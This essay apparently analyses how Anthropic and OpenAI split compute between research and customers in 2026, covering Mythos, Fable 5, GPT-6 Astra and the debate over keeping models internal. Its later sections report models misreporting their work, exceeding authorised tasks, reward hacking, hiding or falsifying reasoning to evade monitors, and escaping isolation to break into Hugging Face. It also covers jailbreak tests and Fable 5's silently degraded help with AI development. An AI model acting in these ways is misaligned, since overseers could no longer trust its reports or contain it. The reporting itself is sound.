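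The research figure also mixes different kinds of spending. It includes the training runs for models that Anthropic went on to sell, without which it would soon have had little to offer. Those runs are large and irregular, so a half-year that includes a big one can look heavy on research. Anthropic also records the expense when the compute becomes available, whether or not it is fully in use. For all these reasons, the fall from 44% to 27% is weak evidence that Anthropic has changed the priority it gives customers.

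Chips also differ in how useful they are for training models and for serving customers. In May 2026, Anthropic rented Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 chips, from Elon Musk's SpaceX. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, its mixture of chip types made it poorly suited to training large models, and Anthropic said it would use the capacity mainly to relax the limits on paying customers. Using chips that are bad for training to serve customers takes little away from research.

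The best evidence of Anthropic's priorities at a given moment is an older report. In *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, Albergotti (2025) reported that most of the million Amazon chips running Claude were serving customers. Anthropic used some of them for training in the evening and paused during the day, when customer demand rose. So at busy hours, serving another customer was worth more than another hour of training, at least on that cluster in October 2025. A chip's opportunity cost can therefore differ between noon and midnight, which a six-month average can't reflect.

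### Why rationing would come before a cut-off

The more chips a developer takes away from customers, the more revenue it gives up by taking another. The customers who stay are those who get the most from the model, and the developer can charge them more because it has less to sell.

Suppose, as an invented example, that customers use 2% less whenever the price rises by 1%. Moving a dollar's worth of compute from serving customers to research loses the $6.80 that they paid for it, but it also lets the developer charge a little more for everything it still sells. With this demand, the higher price makes up for half of the loss, so revenue falls by $3.40.

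| Serving compute kept | Price per dollar of compute | Revenue kept | Revenue lost by moving the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | $6.80 | 100% | $3.40 |
| Half | $9.60 | 71% | $4.80 |
| A quarter | $13.60 | 50% | $6.80 |
| One hundredth | $68 | 10% | $34 |

If the next dollar a developer spent on research were worth $5, it would take a little over half of the serving compute for itself and keep selling the rest at a higher price. It would stop selling altogether only if a research dollar were worth more than the most eager customer would pay for the same compute. Each additional research dollar is also worth less as more compute goes into research. A developer that acted only on the value of its chips would therefore start by capping heavy users, raising prices and steering people to smaller models, and would end outside access last, if ever.

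If Anthropic alone raised its prices, many customers would switch to OpenAI, so the price Anthropic could charge would rise much less than in the table. Its loss on each dollar moved to research would then stay fairly flat, and a developer whose research kept returning more than that could go a long way towards a cut-off. If all the leading developers moved chips to research together, supply would shrink across the market and prices would rise roughly as in the example.

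So far scarcity hasn't pushed Anthropic's prices up. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that lower prices on new models and contract discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. Prices fell partly because newer models are cheaper to run, and Anthropic told investors that it had lowered prices "while preserving our margins". Rivals were also cutting prices. A company may also keep prices below what its scarce chips could fetch because it wants customers to build their businesses on its model, and ration access through usage limits. Outsiders therefore can't infer the value of a chip from the price list.

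### Sales pay for the next chips

The rule so far compares a chip's use in research with its use in sales today, as if the money from sales went to shareholders. But Anthropic spends that money on compute. Moving a dollar of compute to research gives researchers a dollar of compute now. Using it to serve customers instead brings in about $5.50 after fees, which buys $5.50 of research compute later.

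"Later" means 12 to 18 months if Anthropic books compute on the usual terms. Moving the chip to research today is better only if research compute loses more than four fifths of its value in that time, which means halving every five to seven months. According to Epoch AI's figures, chips also become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the company would get more for its money by waiting. Someone who expects AI systems to take over AI research within a year might still think that having the compute early is worth this much. Otherwise, selling is the better way to get research compute.

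Anthropic isn't short of cash at present, which weakens the point. It held $131.7 billion at the end of June, so another dollar of revenue doesn't get it a chip that it couldn't already afford. It lacks chips that suppliers can deliver soon.

But Anthropic has already promised to spend far more than it holds. By 10 November its purchase commitments and leases came to $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic owes much of the committed money whether or not it uses the chips. Revenue at the third quarter's pace would be about $68 billion a year. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said in a podcast early in 2026 that a company would go bankrupt if it planned for demand to grow tenfold in a year and it grew only fivefold, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). A developer in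 this position can't stop selling for long, however valuable its research is, unless investors or a government cover its costs.

These commitments could instead raise the research share of Anthropic's compute further, without any customer losing access. Understanding AI (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is close to saturation, which would explain why revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. If so, Anthropic will have to pay for chips that it can't use to serve customers, and using them for research won't reduce its sales.

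### Renting more chips instead

A developer that wants more research compute can also rent it. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute, and that the five best-supplied developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta) together used less than half, leaving most of it with other users. The estimate is rough, because Google and Meta don't disclose how much of their compute their labs get, and because nobody knows exactly how long chips take to go into service after a sale.

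This changes the break-even rule. If Anthropic can rent another chip, using one for research costs it the price of renting a replacement, so long as that is less than the profit from a customer. Suppose short-term compute costs $3 for what would have cost $1 if booked in advance. Anthropic would do better to pay the $3 than to turn away customers who bring in $5.50. Compute would justify withholding a model only when rented chips cost more than customers pay, or when nobody has any to rent.

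In the third quarter, Anthropic rented $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments, about half of its compute bill for the quarter, at prices it called significantly higher than those of its long-term contracts. Thompson had predicted in April that Anthropic would buy more capacity and pay a high price for it. The expensive compute and a $2 billion accounting charge for a programme that matches employees' donations turned an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic expects to use more short-term compute in the near term, which it would have little need to do if it were planning to free up chips by cutting off customers.

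AI developers may not be able to keep renting more compute. Epoch AI considers a simple case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's AI compute and their compute grows a third faster than the total each year. They double their share in two and a half years and have about 80% in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world makes chips, and a developer that wants more compute for research will have to take it from its own customers. When Epoch AI published this in May 2026, chip rental prices had already risen by about 30% that year, and it thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause.

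Suppliers can limit Anthropic's computing power before then. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) cites reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft weren't providing Anthropic with enough capacity because they increasingly saw it as a competitor. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a milder version of this point in Anthropic's prospectus, which warns that the three companies need compute for their own AI products and could put those first. Like Anthropic, these suppliers have to choose between using their chips for their own AI work and selling access to them, and Microsoft has already made that choice.

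Between May and October 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029. It has also begun to lease capacity in data centres that partners will build and manage for it, with $125.2 billion in rent over five years. These deals make it less likely that Anthropic will have to choose between its researchers and its customers, but most of the capacity isn't available yet. Until it is, Anthropic still faces that choice at busy times unless it rents extra compute short-term, which is expensive.

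### Demand from Anthropic's own researchers

The other side of the rule, the value of compute in research, is much harder to observe. Anthropic publishes one indicator, an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. In September 2026 it announced that Claude had "led" 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic uses "led" to mean that Claude carried out the work under human supervision. In its amended prospectus, the company added that Claude had written more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

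The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is steep, and if it reflects real work, Anthropic's own demand for Claude must have grown with it. But the index doesn't measure the value of a chip. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a company preparing to sell shares benefits from a high score. The index also measures the share of the work that Claude leads, which could be the routine part, and not how much faster the research goes. The accounts don't separate the compute Claude uses when working for Anthropic's staff from the compute used for training runs. If the experiments that AI systems propose use far more chips than the systems themselves, as in the *AI 2027* forecast, Claude's growing role matters mainly because it gives Anthropic more experiments worth running.

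Anthropic itself says the effect could become large. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports a new risk warning in the amended prospectus that Anthropic "may imminently" reach the point its own safety policy defines as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Lawyers put warnings into prospectuses to protect companies from lawsuits, so this one is better evidence that Anthropic thinks such progress is possible than that it is close.

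Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the original filing as a plan to "close the loop", meaning to have AI systems improve AI systems, and as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Someone who believes this won't value research by the sales it adds next year. At a company value of $1 trillion, moving $1 billion of compute from customers to research is worthwhile if it raises that value by a little more than half a percent. That may be a small increase for a company that expects to automate its own research, but $1 billion was about two fifths of what Anthropic spent on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, and it would have increased research compute by only a sixth. Investors would have to believe that the extra sixth was worth more than the lost sales, which are part of the reason they value the company at $1 trillion.

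Anthropic also has more freedom than most companies to ignore such calculations. As a public benefit corporation, it has to weigh its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI, alongside its shareholders' financial interests. After the share sale, the seven co-founders will control 50.1% of shareholder votes on most matters, and an independent trust will be able to choose a majority of the board. Public shareholders couldn't force Anthropic to release a model it wanted to keep, or stop it from selling one that would have earned more if used for its own research.

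## Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In the first half of 2026, while Anthropic was short of chips, it kept its strongest model from the public for two months and then put a version of it on general sale. Three days later, it switched the model off because of a US government order. Nearly all of its published reasons for withholding the model were about hacking, but a leaked draft also mentioned the cost of running it.

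### Mythos Preview, February to April

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, according to the model's safety report, *System Card* (2026). Early signs in training suggested the model would be very capable, so Anthropic spent 24 hours beforehand checking whether it might damage the company's own systems. This was its first such review before giving a model to staff.

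In March, Anthropic accidentally revealed the model by leaving close to 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft blog post about Mythos, where anyone could search them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that Anthropic had described the model in the draft as expensive to run and not ready for general release. The Decoder, a technology news site, quoted the draft's statements that Mythos was "very expensive for us to serve" and that Anthropic wanted to make it "much more efficient before any general release". Anthropic confirmed that a small group of early-access customers was already testing the model.

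On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. It gave the model to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for fixing flaws in important software before attackers find them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, eleven companies and nonprofits joined as launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. The terms restricted the model to cybersecurity, so Google, for example, couldn't use it to speed up its own AI research.

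Anthropic wrote in the system card that its decision to restrict Mythos Preview was "largely due to" the model's hacking skills. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. No rule required the restriction. Anthropic has a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but it judged those risks low and said the policy was not the reason for the restriction.

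### Whether cost was a reason

Anthropic didn't name the cost of serving Mythos as a reason for limiting its release on the Glasswing page or in the system card's account of the release decision. In the leaked draft, cost was an obstacle to general release, while concern about hacking determined who would get the model first, because Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start. The leaked files show that someone at Anthropic considered cost an obstacle in March, but they don't prove what its managers finally decided, since the company called them "early drafts of content considered for publication".

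The price suggests the same. Anthropic charged Glasswing members $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The output price was about four times what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.5's output.

The programme was small and used few chips. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million of free use. If customers would have paid $6.80 per dollar of compute for Mythos, the average for the first half of 2026, the full $100 million would have cost Anthropic about $15 million in compute. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving its paying customers in the same six months. The restricted release therefore spared it a large compute bill, whether or not it intended this.

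### What the staff had in the meantime

Anthropic's researchers had access to Mythos Preview before Glasswing. The company wrote in the system card that it had used the model "extensively in the course of our day-to-day work" and looked for work that it could automate. It concluded that the model wasn't close to replacing its researchers and engineers, especially senior ones.

The evidence for this is thin. One of the 18 people Anthropic surveyed thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four more gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. Those who doubted it pointed to weak judgement and trouble managing vague, week-long tasks. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of research skill that they could no longer show that it fell short. Anthropic's threshold for concern is a model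 that compresses two years of AI progress into one. The company decided that Mythos Preview didn't reach that threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

Outsiders got access in stages. The table counts how long each group waited after Anthropic's staff.

| Group | First access in 2026 | Days after the staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff (early version) | 24 February | 0 |
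| A few early-access customers | By 26 March | 30 at most |
| About 50 Glasswing members | 7 April | 42 |
| About 150 more organisations | From 2 June | 98 or more |
| The public, through Fable 5 | 9 June | 105 |

If the uplift from the best model doubles every six months, as in the earlier example, a 105-day lag gives staff about a 1.5-fold advantage. The lag was shorter than the seven months for GPT-4, although the GPT-4 count starts at an earlier stage of development.

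### The public version

On 2 June Anthropic opened Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need very strong safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built yet. One week later it released Claude Fable 5, which it described as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use.

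Anthropic had said that the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise, and for Fable 5 it gave up much of the precision. Separate AI systems called classifiers watch for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it, and the user sees a notice. At launch this happened to most requests about biology or chemistry, including harmless ones. Still, fewer than 5% of all sessions triggered a classifier, according to Anthropic's launch post.

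An outside contest produced no universal jailbreak (a single trick that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of tasks) in more than 1,000 hours. The British government's AI testing institute did make progress towards one in a short trial. Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told Fortune (2026) that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails".

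But Fable 5 also cost 60% less than Mythos Preview had nine weeks earlier, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. In May Anthropic had rented the Colossus 1 data centre to serve more customers. The better safeguards, lower price and additional chips all arrived within a few weeks of each other, so one can't tell from the release date which of them Anthropic had been waiting for.

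On the day it launched Fable 5 in June, Anthropic also released Claude Mythos 5, but only to Glasswing members. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model at the same price, without the cybersecurity safeguards. The two need about the same amount of compute to produce a token, so a shortage of chips can't explain why Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everybody and Mythos 5 to a small group.

A shortage of chips does explain another limit in the launch post. Customers who pay by the token got Fable 5 immediately and in full. Subscribers on flat monthly fees had it included in their plans until 22 June, after which they would have to buy credits to use it. Anthropic promised to restore it to their plans "when sufficient capacity allows". A developer that is short of chips and wants to keep selling would limit these subscribers because their extra requests bring in no extra money.

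### Limits on help with AI research

As another safeguard, Anthropic limited how well Fable 5 would help with "frontier LLM (large language model) development". It left this out of the launch post and disclosed it on page 13 of a 319-page system card. The passage, which Willison quoted, lists as examples building pre-training pipelines, infrastructure for spreading a training run over many chips, and designing AI chips.

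Unlike the others, this safeguard at first weakened Fable 5's own answers without notifying the user, rather than switching to an older model. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback* lists the methods, which included changing the user's prompt, using steering vectors to push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction, and a light form of extra training. Someone building a training system could have received worse advice without knowing it. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

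Anthropic gave its reasons in the system card. Recent models could now speed up their own development, and the company feared "accelerating other AI developers in building powerful AI systems" without matching safeguards. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reproduces this passage. Anthropic also argued that its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and a technical limit would enforce that ban against the people most willing to ignore it.

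Dean Ball called the policy "shockingly hostile", and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called it "appalling", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Much of the anger was about the secrecy. Within two days of the launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the limits visible. But it kept the limits, which Willison thought it should have dropped.

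*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, an otherwise critical forum post, acknowledges that the safeguard's stated target is narrower than AI research in general. Most academics don't build pre-training pipelines for frontier models, though some outside researchers reported refusals on much smaller projects. The safeguard restricts work close to the core of Anthropic's own business. The company's researchers use Claude to build the next Claude, and the limits presumably don't apply to them, since the stated worry is about other developers.

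Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse. In a post that Fortune quoted, he wrote that whichever lab has the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else should be free to. By definition, the frontier would then stop advancing, but only until a rival passed the leader, and the rival would then have to accept the same rule. The proposal also does nothing about developers with weak safeguards, which was Anthropic's stated worry. Howard does have a point about the overall pace of AI development, which Anthropic also listed among its concerns. Anthropic's own use of its models adds to that pace, and a limit on outsiders doesn't restrict that use.

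Safety and competitive motives are hard to separate in this safeguard. It slows down careful rivals as well as careless ones, and the terms of service forbid all competing models, however safe their makers are. Understanding AI interpreted the safeguard as a sign that Anthropic feared rivals, particularly in China, would use Claude to build competing models. Saving compute is the easiest motive to rule out, since 0.03% of traffic uses hardly any chips.

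### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, as it announced the same day in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available, so Glasswing members who hadn't yet moved off Mythos Preview presumably kept access to it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

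The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which supplies much of Anthropic's compute. The researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic argued that the findings were minor. In its tests, weaker models such as Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic also objected that the order gave no details of the government's concern, and that recalling models over such narrow findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

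Most of what outsiders know about the finding comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing it down. The company reports that government researchers who tested the safeguards before and after the fix thought them extraordinarily strong. Its relations with the administration were already bad, because the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over limits on military use of its models. But hostility to Anthropic can't fully explain the administration's actions, since it also pressed OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 that month.

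The models came back in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", according to a letter described in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Anthropic then restored it for some US organisations but had to coordinate with the government over access for the rest of Glasswing, including its foreign members. Allied governments noticed this dependence on the US government. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

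Anthropic made concessions during the talks. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, technical staff to work with the government's testers, and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Anthropic did not say how much computing power it would provide, but those chips could otherwise have served customers or run experiments.

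The suspension doesn't fit the prediction that companies would hoard their best models, because Anthropic wanted to sell Fable 5 and the government stopped it. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign staff from using the models, and many of them may work on research. Anthropic didn't say whether its American staff kept using the models.

### The later versions

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences. It also adjusted the safeguards and cut costs for some users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed by late November, again as two versions of one model. By then security teams and life scientists could apply for the less restricted version through verification programmes instead of waiting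 for an invitation. Output from Mythos 5.2 cost $40 per million tokens, about a third of Mythos Preview's price.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page reports that the public version, Fable 5.2, scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, while the restricted version, Mythos 5.2, scored 75.3%. The difference comes from tasks where the safeguards were triggered. For hacking and protein design, Anthropic lists only the restricted version's score. In Anthropic's own comparison on one difficult coding test, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. The public could therefore use one of the strongest coding models on sale, though not for hacking or some kinds of biology.

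### Which motive fits

Safety best explains the restrictions on Mythos. Anthropic chose its partners for the importance of their software and limited them to security work. It then released the same model to everyone with its security abilities blocked, and it has kept the unblocked version for vetted users through each new generation. If Anthropic had wanted to save chips, it would have had no reason to treat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differently.

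A shortage of compute was probably a second reason Anthropic did not release Mythos generally in April. Thompson, who writes the Stratechery newsletter, suspected at the time that a general release would have worsened the shortage, and the leaked draft supports him. We don't know whether Anthropic would have released Mythos that month if it had been safe but expensive. It might have sold the model to anybody willing to pay $125 per million tokens, the price it charged a limited group, and let the price keep demand down. The shortage also visibly affected the June launch. Subscribers lost the model from their plans, though they could still buy it.

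The wide release counts against the most common prediction of 2025, that companies would keep their best research models to themselves. More of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected this than expected companies to release them. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps its best models and sells the public a weaker, cheaper one. Anthropic gave its customers the full model after 105 days and kept releasing successors even as Claude took on more of the company's research. The company had also filed confidentially for a share sale shortly before Fable 5 came out, which gave it a reason to show investors growing revenue.

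But the prediction was about models that could do a large share of AI research, and Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview couldn't. Anthropic also didn't release everything, and by August its staff were relying on the unreleased Model 2.

Part of the prediction also came true in a way the interview question didn't cover. The interviewees' most common reason for expecting secrecy was that a company wouldn't want to speed up its rivals. Anthropic acted on that concern but still sold the model. It blocked the part of the model's ability that would help a competitor build another one, which affected about three requests in every 10,000.

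## OpenAI's unreleased models and the debate over internal-only use

Before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, OpenAI had also held back a model. In the summer of 2025, an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. OpenAI planned to keep that model in-house for months, and in August it released a different one, GPT-5.

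AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest essay in an online magazine, treats the olympiad model as one sign that developers increasingly have internal systems well ahead of the ones they sell. Developers ordinarily hold models back to test and refine them. The essay adds that they also want to avoid helping competitors, but it offers no evidence that OpenAI held the olympiad model back for that reason. Skill at contest problems is also different from skill at AI research, and a wait of several months before release was normal, as it had been for GPT-4. A better example in the essay is "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant that Google trained on its own private data and offers only to its own engineers.

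### GPT-6 Astra and its hacking skills

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would slow work on GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra's hacking skills had reached Critical, the higher of the two levels of concern in the Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily, so government pressure doesn't seem to have been the main cause.

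The delay before public release was short. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September and began offering it to a limited set of organisations two days later (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Paying ChatGPT users and API customers were due to get access within days. Their version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers got the full cyber abilities. Anthropic had separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5 in much the same way.

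Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas. OpenAI could have kept Astra in limited release to save those chips for its researchers, but it sold the model widely and successfully. The Standard's *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, a Reuters story from later that month, reports that Astra had about 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by the expense platform Ramp, compared with about 8% for Claude Fable. Anthropic responded by considering a new release of its own, even though its chief executive had just called for a slowdown, which shows that a rival's success in the market can push a developer to release a model sooner.

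Before any OpenAI staff could use Astra, the model had to pass a new test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). OpenAI also encrypted the saved copies of the model and monitored everything it did, including its written reasoning.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October through ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, it announced that it had shelved the release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the update behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. The update sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks that testers had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described this as a trade-off. *OpenAI delays new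 AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent. A more persistent model may also keep trying when it lacks permission.

Jain told CNBC that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, "but when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar", according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Her remark implies that a model can fail the standard for customers and still be good enough for staff. OpenAI didn't say whether its researchers went on using GPT-6.1 Astra. If they did, the decision widened the model access gap, though for a reason unrelated to chips.

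Withholding this update would have freed very little compute unless the new version needed far more computing per answer, because customers who didn't get it went on using GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had also added two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to its range the week before, and a spokesperson promised more soon.

The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Seven weeks is little time to pre-train a model of this size from scratch, so OpenAI probably continued training the model underlying GPT-6.1, although it may already have been training another. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new version beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of multistep professional work at a fraction of the cost.

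Outsiders can't easily tell how much OpenAI fixed. According to the model's safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Jain had given poor reporting to users as one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. The quoted comparison is with GPT-6, so it doesn't show how much GPT-6.2 improved on the shelved model.

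The same report contains stronger evidence about withholding. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined this as roughly the effect of giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. People who predicted in 2025 that companies would keep their best models had this kind of skill in mind, but OpenAI put this model on sale. It addressed the risk of copying separately, by strengthening its protections against distillation. The High threshold is well short of a system that does AI research by itself, and OpenAI might withhold such a system when it has one.

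### A model that outsiders know by its proofs

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it hasn't released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

In November, Anthropic did something similar when one of its mathematicians, Levent Alpöge, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with the help of a research version of Claude. The hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, had been open for more than 150 years. The communities that maintain Lean, the proof-checking software, and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, said they had verified the proof, according to Exame.

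These results show that both companies had in-house models that could do things their public models hadn't been known to do. They don't show what the companies gave up to run them, and neither company has said how many chips the work took. OpenAI has tested its models on open mathematics problems for more than a year, so some of this computing was evaluation. The results were also good publicity. Mathematics is different from automated AI research, which is the use that would make a developer want its chips back from customers. A company that expected to profit from a model mainly by speeding up its own research would gain little from showing rivals how strong the model was.

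### The debate of November 2026

By then, people inside both companies were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and reserve them for internal use. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models. Mills, the Axios reporter, published her account of the debate on 24 November after speaking to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. They told her that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests.

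The sources said that as models become more capable, they get better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, which can include getting around safety restrictions. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch it breaking rules, but according to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for whoever is checking. In its report on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI similarly found that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

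Mills's sources gave neither scarce compute nor the fear of helping rivals as a reason. Some of them also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. If they are right, the executives are the people least likely to reserve a model for internal use, because a model kept in-house earns no sales revenue. OpenAI had further reasons to sell, since it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its public listing until 2027.

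The account doesn't identify the models, how many of the sources worked at each company, or how many favoured each option. It also doesn't establish that senior managers at either company planned internal-only use. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), a Hong Kong technology site's report on the story, stresses that a debate isn't a formal decision to stop releases, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra only a week earlier. Alarmed people are also more likely than others to talk to a reporter. Inc. Russia adds that nobody outside the companies can check how dangerous the unreleased models are, because the companies keep their characteristics secret.

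OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, one of them is a "safety case", which gathers evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. Anthropic's spokesperson responded to the internal-only idea by saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models, and that it may slow down or hold a model back even if doing so hurts the company.

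Anthropic's objection is strong for dangers that come from the model itself. During an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Some of the models involved were unreleased, so a policy against releasing them would have made no difference. Models that staff use have more freedom than those in training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, acknowledges that employees can give a model access to the internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI has therefore built a "control room" that can cut off a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

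Keeping a model in-house does more to prevent misuse and distillation by outsiders than to prevent the model from deceiving its developers. The employees who favour internal-only use and Anthropic's spokesperson therefore disagree partly about which danger is worse. Several of Mills's sources mainly fear deception, and internal-only use does little to address that fear. The AI Futures Project's post against delaying public deployment reached a similar conclusion months earlier.

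Some insiders proposed a compromise in which companies would keep their frontier models to themselves and give outsiders access only through products for business, science and mathematics, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. A drug company, for example, might submit a question about a protein and get an analysis without having open-ended use of the model behind it. That would make misuse and distillation harder. It would also keep the customers who pay most for each chip, which a company short of compute should do under the break-even rule. A developer could adopt the compromise for either reason, and outsiders would have trouble telling which.

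### The pauses in internal work

For parts of 2026, OpenAI's internal work shrank while outside access grew, and Anthropic also held back some internal work. One would expect the opposite if developers were taking chips from customers to speed up their own research.

| When | What the company stopped or delayed | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI: certain frontier training, including some for Astra | To strengthen the isolation and monitoring of training |
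| August 2026 | OpenAI: many workloads involving Astra, until it had moved them to stricter environments | Astra's possible Critical hacking skills |
| 20 September to 1 October 2026 | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training had got past the network barriers |
| Undisclosed, before late November 2026 | Anthropic: pre-training of a recent model | More time for security |
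| Undisclosed, before late November 2026 | Anthropic: some tests that gave models internet access | Stricter rules for evaluations |

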